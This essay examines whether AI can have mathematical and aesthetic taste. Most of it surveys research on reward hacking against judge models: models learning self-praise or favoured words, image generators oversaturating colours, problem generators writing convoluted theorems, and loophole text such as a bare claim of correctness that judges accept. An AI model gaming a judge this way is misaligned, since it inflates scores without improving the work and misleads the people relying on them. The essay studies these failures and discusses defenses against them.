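Braverman argues that human taste is partly a decision about what to value. Mathematicians used to be able to judge a result by whether it helped to solve a famous hard problem. Now that machines can solve such problems on demand, he wants mathematicians to decide openly which questions are worth discussing. Outsiders may call this moving the goalposts, but he considers it part of the job, just as nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold on the day someone discovered how to make it.

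The idea is older than language models. Venkatesh quotes Edward Huntington, who studied systems of axioms and wrote in 1937 that the axioms determine the answer to a question but do not make anyone ask it. Huntington traced the question to "the realm of human volition". In Harris's *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson recalls that the meeting emphasized what mathematicians want to happen, whereas people in technology tend to ask what will happen.

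But many mathematicians would now say that their predecessors were wrong about Heegner, which would be impossible if value were only a decision. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* offers a reasonable compromise by separating a personal part of taste from a more objective one. A definition that unifies three apparently unrelated phenomena is better almost regardless of who is judging, while a dislike of a fashionable field is personal. Braverman's argument is strongest when a community has to choose among several fruitful directions.

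For choices of that kind, a test of agreement measures how well a model predicts what people will choose. That is useful, but it is different from taking part in the choice, just as forecasting an election is different from voting in it. A model that ranks the options differently from the community isn't necessarily wrong, though it would be a poor guide to what the community wants.

The prediction also depends on which choices the model was trained on. Zibrowius points out that mathematicians rarely write grant proposals promising a more digestible proof of a known theorem, because funding goes to new results. He suggests these priorities may have been wrong. If mathematicians now decide to reward explanation more, the predictions of a model trained on past grants and prizes will match their choices less often, even though the model hasn't changed.

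In Quanta Magazine's discussion, Venkatesh expects machines to change mathematicians' values so quickly that testing machines against present values may not make much sense. Someone with thousands of theorems to sort this year still has to use present values, because no others are available. But Venkatesh's prediction does mean that a test needs to specify whose judgments it uses and when those people made them. If they have started to rely on models to judge what is interesting, their agreement with the models could rise for that reason alone. Researchers should therefore collect the human judgments before anyone sees the model's.

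## What happens when a system is trained to please a judge of beauty?

AI companies have begun training models to have better taste. In August 2026, Fast Company Middle East reported that startups were promising to encode taste into AI, and that the largest labs were considering how to extend their models to subjective work such as writing and design. People can't rate millions of drafts, so the scores used in training usually come from a reward model. This allows taste-hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving the work.

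"Taste-hacking" is not an established term. Researchers usually call the problem reward hacking, whatever the reward was meant to measure, and it is also a case of Goodhart's law. A separate name is useful mainly because taste is hard to check. Someone can catch a program that cheats on a coding test by running it on new inputs, but no comparable check exposes a dull theorem with a high score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which raising the score further lowers the true quality. Taste-hacking also includes the milder case in which the score keeps rising but quality stops improving.

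### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose the quality of a system's proofs is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the expected best score

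2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5.

Half of the variance in scores comes from quality, so on average half of a high score also comes from quality. The winning proof's expected quality is therefore about 1.8, and the rest of its score is error in its favor.

Selection still helps a lot. A proof picked at random has an expected quality of 0, and even a perfect judge picking from 100 proofs would reach only 2.5. Picking from 10,000 proofs instead of 100 would raise the expected score to about 5.4 and the expected quality to about 2.7. The gap between score and quality widens as the number of proofs grows, but a higher score still means a better proof on average.

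That changes if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose one proof in a hundred contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its quality. A batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such proof, which then nearly always wins. The winner's expected quality falls from 1.8 to about 0.8. Errors have heavy tails when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the tails are heavy enough, a larger search mostly finds larger errors.

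Training can do more damage than selection, because selection only chooses among proofs that the system would have written anyway. A system that earns 10 extra points for a phrase will learn to put it in every proof. Training thus leads the system to write proofs that trigger the judge's errors, so a larger sample won't average those errors out.

### The early scaling study

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, is the best-known early measurement of this effect. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models to imitate it, optimized a language model against one of the proxies, and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

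They plotted the gold score against how far the language model had drifted from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is 0 if the trained model writes exactly as it did at the start and grows as its output becomes less like that. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and how much data it was trained on. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. It is back to 0 when d is about 7.4, and any further training leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

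The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them well. However, both studies used a model in place of human raters, so they show how two models' scores diverge. Human ratings might have started to fall earlier or later than the gold model's scores did.

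### Length and confident style

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of an essay, so reward hacking is hard to tell from real improvement. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding known biases. They trained a small language model on instruction-following tasks and medical questions, with a judge model scoring each answer against a rubric. An answer earned a bonus of 0.5 if it contained a planted feature: certain words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. Because they recorded the bonus separately, they could see whether the rest of the score was improving.

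The model exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. Its total reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On instruction-following, it began exploiting the favored words after about 116 training steps and self-praise after about 478. It began exploiting a bias sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. This is a bad sign for aesthetic judges. Length and confidence often accompany good work, so a system would probably learn to exploit a bias toward either early in training.

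The hacking also made the model worse at its task. Ordinary training raised its score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On a writing benchmark, the self-praising model's score fell from 4.5 to 3.3. Medical training without the bonus also lowered the writing score, to 4.1, so the bonus explains only part of that loss.

Correcting for length alone may not help much, because a system can still gain from other features of style. In the study of direct training on preferences, a penalty for length changed how the models drifted but did not fix over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

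*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (The Star, 2026) reports that Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate variations on a plain passage about a man walking in the rain. The models gave high marks for literary quality to near-nonsense such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Henry Shevlin, who studies AI at Cambridge, doubted that people are so different, and some human readers might also be impressed. But a system trained on these ratings could produce such phrases without limit.

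An image generator trained to please a judge can learn to use vivid color, much as a language model can learn to write confident prose. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to score well on HPS, which predicts which images people prefer. The generator's colors became unrealistically saturated, and many images had distorted objects or duplicated limbs. The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such flaws. HPS scored the flawless image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. Aesthetic Score, another common measure, did so in only 84, so a generator could raise it by making more distorted images.

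The images' realism did rise with training, from 0.36 to 0.45 on a separate benchmark. But in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), people rated a generator's images lower in quality after it was trained on a similar preference score.

### Imitating prized forms

A system can also imitate the look of admired work. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that language models are prone to producing kitsch, which they define as work that has the surface of art but relies on stock emotions and familiar forms. They attribute this to training, in which models learn first to produce likely text and then to produce text people like. To test whether readers notice kitsch, they took ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a story of the same length from a summary of each premise. Then 101 people compared the pairs without knowing who had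 written which story.

Readers enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of comparisons and called it kitschier in 59.5%. How often they called it kitschier depended heavily on what they meant by kitsch. Readers who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content called the AI story kitschier in 85.1% of judgments, compared with 31.8% for those who defined it as bad art. Readers who associated kitsch with being easy to read were more likely to enjoy the AI story when they found it kitschier (80%) than when they did not (52%).

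A reward based on enjoyment would therefore be higher for these AI stories than for the prizewinners. The experiment doesn't show that training on people's preferences caused the kitsch, because it didn't compare the model with one trained without them. It also used only one model, from 2024.

Judges of images can have the same preference for familiar forms. Guo, Qian and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that image generators trained on average taste "quietly sanitize" requests for pictures that deliberately depart from it. A newer version of HPS scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23 and AI clip art at about 10 to 15. A generator of cheerful clip art should not imitate Munch by default, but the score would penalize it for doing so even when a user had asked for something like *The Scream*.

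Rewarding originality would not necessarily solve this, because a system can also imitate the signs of originality. *What is Good* (2026) reports that a judge model gave competent news writing 6 out of 10 and literary writing that takes aesthetic risks 9 or 10. Its explanations of high scores used words such as "masterful" and "controlled". A system trained on such scores could learn which apparent risks reliably score well, and so avoid the chance of failure that comes with a real risk.

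### Preference for machine-made work

If a judge model prefers the kind of text that models write, a system can raise its score by sounding more like a model. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had human raters and a judge model rate 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, on a scale up to 5. Neither the human raters nor the judge model knew who had written each story.

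| Quality | Human stories, rated by people | AI stories, rated by people | Human stories, rated by the judge | AI stories, rated by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People saw no significant difference between the two groups on any of these qualities. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all four and gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity and value. Those identical top scores can't be used to choose among the AI stories or to reward a system in training for writing better ones.

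It wasn't much better at ranking the human stories. Its ratings had a rank correlation with people's of 0.01 for surprise and 0.23 for creativity. Its creativity ratings were closest to its ratings of elaboration, meaning detail and development, while people's were closer to novelty, surprise and value. Training a system on these ratings would reward it for adding detail.

Judge models seem to be biased more toward machine prose in general than toward their own writing. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that they preferred machine-written summaries to human ones, even when a smaller model had written them. Bias toward a judge's own model family can be small. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favored their own families 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more than other judges did, while a Qwen judge favored its own family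 2.8 points less.

Judges trained specifically on stories do better. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave judges 1,133 sets of four stories and asked which story in each set people preferred. The best existing judge was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories was right 75.0% of the time. These figures may be too high, because in most cases four language models had first chosen the preferred story by vote and people only verified the choice. Existing reward models also tended to favor AI stories over human ones.

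People may share some of a judge's preference for machine work. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that viewers who saw no labels preferred AI images to human paintings in a similar style. A judge with the same preference would predict these viewers' taste correctly, even if an art critic disagreed with it.

### Loss of variety

A judge that reads one work at a time cannot detect when a work nearly repeats an earlier one. If nothing else limits the system, its best strategy is to find one high-scoring work and repeat it, as the chess puzzle generator did in its first runs.

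Models' output can lack variety even before they are trained on a judge's scores. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), a simulation in which AI worked alone produced 100 campaigns that all scored 8 out of 10 for quality. But they scored 31.8 on a measure of how much each campaign differed from the average one, compared with 53.7 for campaigns that people made with a generic AI assistant. A reader would need to see several of the AI campaigns to notice how similar they were.

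Different models may also converge on the same style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) had several models revise 86 human essays from before ChatGPT existed, in response to experts' comments. On a map of the essays' meaning and style, every model moved them in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays. Switching models would therefore not have restored much variety.

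### Text aimed at the judge

The crudest way to raise a score is to write something that makes the judge malfunction. Judge models that compare an answer with a reference solution sometimes accept a lone bracket, or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested whether one can predict which of these flaws a system will exploit. Their prediction uses a quantity they call exposure:

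exposure = how often the system writes the text × how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose a system uses one trick 10 times in 10,000 answers and another 50 times, and the judge accepts the first 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The first trick earns 9 rewards and the second earns 30, so training should reinforce the second sooner, even though the judge is better at catching it.

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems in 36 runs with seven judges. In 12 of the runs, the model exploited a flaw in the judge. The first trick to take over had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the trick the judge accepted most often in only 6. To know how a judge will fail, one therefore has to test it on what the system tends to write.

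This happened only because the researchers had first taught the model to write the tricks occasionally. Without that preparation, it almost never wrote them, and no trick took over within 300 training steps. It also happened only on hard problems. Training compares each answer with others to the same problem, and on a hard problem the trick may be the only answer rewarded, which gives that reward more weight. Producing a beautiful proof is also hard, so training with a judge of beauty could have the same problem, though these judges checked only correctness.

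### What has happened in mathematics and design

Much of the evidence so far comes from other fields. The experiments on self-praise used medical questions and instructions, those on kitsch and machine prose used fiction, and those on variety used campaigns and essays. For research ideas, the closest evidence is Scientific Thinker, which got most of its improvement from a judge that had not learned from citations. That these results apply to mathematical beauty is an inference, but a reasonable one where the results come from how judges and training work in general.

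Some of the same problems have appeared in mathematics itself. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained one model to invent problems in Lean and another to solve them, so that the inventions would prepare the solver for 3,323 target problems. An invented problem earned more if it was hard but solvable:

reward for difficulty = 1 − share of attempts that solved it,

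or 0 if nobody solved it or it was among the easiest 30%.

The inventor learned to write problems that were hard for uninteresting reasons. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the target problems, and more than 80% of them joined several alternatives with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. Lean checked every proof, so the rewarded problems were all correctly proved theorems, but they didn't help the solver with its targets.

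To remedy this, the researchers used a copy of the original model as a judge, without training it any further on the task's rewards. The judge scored each problem for elegance and for relevance to its target, and the researchers multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty. A convoluted problem that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts might earn 0.75 for difficulty and 0.2 from the judge, for a total reward of 0.15. A cleaner one that it gets right in 4 of 8 might earn 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 0.45. With this judge, the problems stayed about as short and simple as the targets. The estimated share of targets that the solver would eventually solve rose from 65.5% to 67.1%. This gain of 1.6 points is small, but larger than the 1.1 points that Bailey and colleagues consider uncertain.

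A system trained for 200 rounds to invent problems, with a reward that included elegance, didn't find a way to cheat that reward. This is encouraging, but the elegance scores were high from the start, so the system could gain little by raising them. In a long earlier trial run, the researchers had also read the invented problems, noted their flaws and rewritten the judge's instructions to penalize those flaws. A judge whose scores left more room for improvement, or whose instructions nobody had refined, might do much worse.

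Other provers that learn from invented problems have similar troubles. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, also start from the observation that the models inventing the problems drift toward artificially complex theorems of no fundamental interest. In *CompassPlay* (2026), the inventor was rewarded for problems that trained the solver in a useful direction, judged by proofs the solver had already found. The inventor's instructions included some of those proofs, and it learned to copy them.

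The clearest cases of taste-hacking in design are the chess puzzles that scored well because of pointless checks, and the image generators. The missing experiment in mathematics would train a prover on a judge's ratings of beauty, pause training at several points, and have mathematicians compare correct proofs from each stage without knowing which came later. If the judge's scores kept rising after the mathematicians' preferences leveled off, the prover would be taste-hacking.

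### Defenses

The simplest defense is to give no reward to incorrect work, so that a system earns nothing for the elegant-looking wrong proofs that weaker models often write. But correct mathematics can still get steadily less interesting, as it did with Bailey and colleagues' inventor. The correctness check also has to be reliable, which Lean is and a judge model may not be.

Regular ratings by people whose answers are never used in the reward can show whether quality is still improving. Such ratings revealed the decline in image quality that did not show up in the preference score. But if engineers repeatedly use the same panel's ratings to choose among versions of a system, they are optimizing for that panel too, so the panel needs new members and new works to rate.

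The choice of judges also matters. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), models imitated acclaimed authors. Trained writers preferred the AI versions only after the models had trained on the authors' complete works, while ordinary readers preferred them even when the models had only a prompt. A panel of ordinary readers would therefore have missed the weakness that the trained writers saw. Klinge and colleagues' results suggest that a panel should answer more than "Which did you enjoy more?"

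Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In the example of picking the best of 100, averaging the scores of three judges with independent errors would raise the winner's expected quality from about 1.8 to 2.2. If all three make the same errors, it stays at 1.8. A majority vote among judges from different companies can cancel one model family's small preference for its own writing, but not a shared preference for machine prose.

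Adding a second judge helps more when it is designed to detect a known flaw. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with a model that checks whether the requested objects are present, the images were still oversaturated and distorted. They then used about 200 labeled images to tune another judge to detect distortions, and it gave the better image a higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. Some of the aesthetic gain from HPS alone may therefore have come from changes that made the images less realistic.

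This approach only works for flaws that someone knows about. Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a rule in four of their runs, and in all four the model exploited another. After publishing an earlier version of the nonsense test, Heilig noticed that GPT began to call some of the exact test phrases a "literary experiment" but still gave high marks to other nonsense. This suggests that OpenAI had taught it to recognize those phrases.

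Engineers can preserve variety by rewarding it directly. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reverses the usual priorities by making variety the main goal in training and quality a minimum requirement. In mathematics, *CompassPlay* reduced copying by giving more weight to novel problems, and solved as many problems as a rival method with 40% less computing time. Any such reward needs a measure of similarity, which a system can also exploit. The chess generator did this by changing pieces that were irrelevant to the solution.

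Engineers can also limit how far a system drifts from its starting point, usually by subtracting from its reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained system and the original. This penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with the penalty did not have a measurably better gold score than one that had drifted equally far without it. *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports that the penalty reduces reward hacking in image generators but also limits how much they improve.

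In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that how well the penalty works depends on the judge's largest errors. If the errors have light tails, a system trained with a small enough penalty can still become much better. If they have heavy tails, a system can get an arbitrarily high average reward while being no better than at the start. It can write as before nearly all the time and, very rarely, produce something the judge vastly overrates, so it hardly drifts from its starting behavior. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, but they did not test judges of beauty.

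### Changes in human taste

All of these defenses rely on people, whose taste may shift toward what machines produce. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar, and machine work is becoming familiar. Fast Company Middle East reports that the look of Claude Design, a tool Anthropic launched in April 2026, is already spreading across the internet. If people come to like that look because they see it everywhere, a fresh panel will approve of it, and reward models trained on the panel's ratings will give it higher scores.

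Experiments show that AI can change human judgments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of studies with 1,401 people, none of which tested judgments of beauty. People who interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. The effect was larger than when people interacted with one another, and participants often didn't notice it.

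There is larger-scale evidence from spoken language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, which found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) notes that some of these words were already spreading, so AI may only have sped them up. Proving that AI caused the change would require following speakers for years and recording how much AI text they read. People can also pick up a word without finding it beautiful.

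*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had scientists rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves and found that their standards shifted between the two. But each scientist rated only one idea twice, and may have judged it differently the second time just because it was familiar. With only two waves, the study also can't show whether standards keep shifting or settle.

Experts may lose confidence before their taste changes. In interviews after Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, some of the trained writers who had preferred AI writing were shaken when they found out, and questioned what good writing is. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (2026) also found that readers tended to prefer scientific texts polished by a model, especially for clarity and excitement, though many of them disliked the idea of AI writing. These findings show that people like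 some machine prose now, but can't show whether the same people would have liked it less five years ago.

In mathematics, researchers could test for a shift in taste by repeating old surveys. Inglis and Aberdein's first survey about the proof of Sylvester's theorem dates from 2016, six years before ChatGPT. A similar group could rate the same proof today, and researchers could compare the ratings of those who read AI proofs every week with the ratings of those who rarely see one. Any difference would be hard to interpret if people with unusual tastes are more likely to use AI, so it would be better to start tracking mathematicians over time now, while some still read mostly human proofs.
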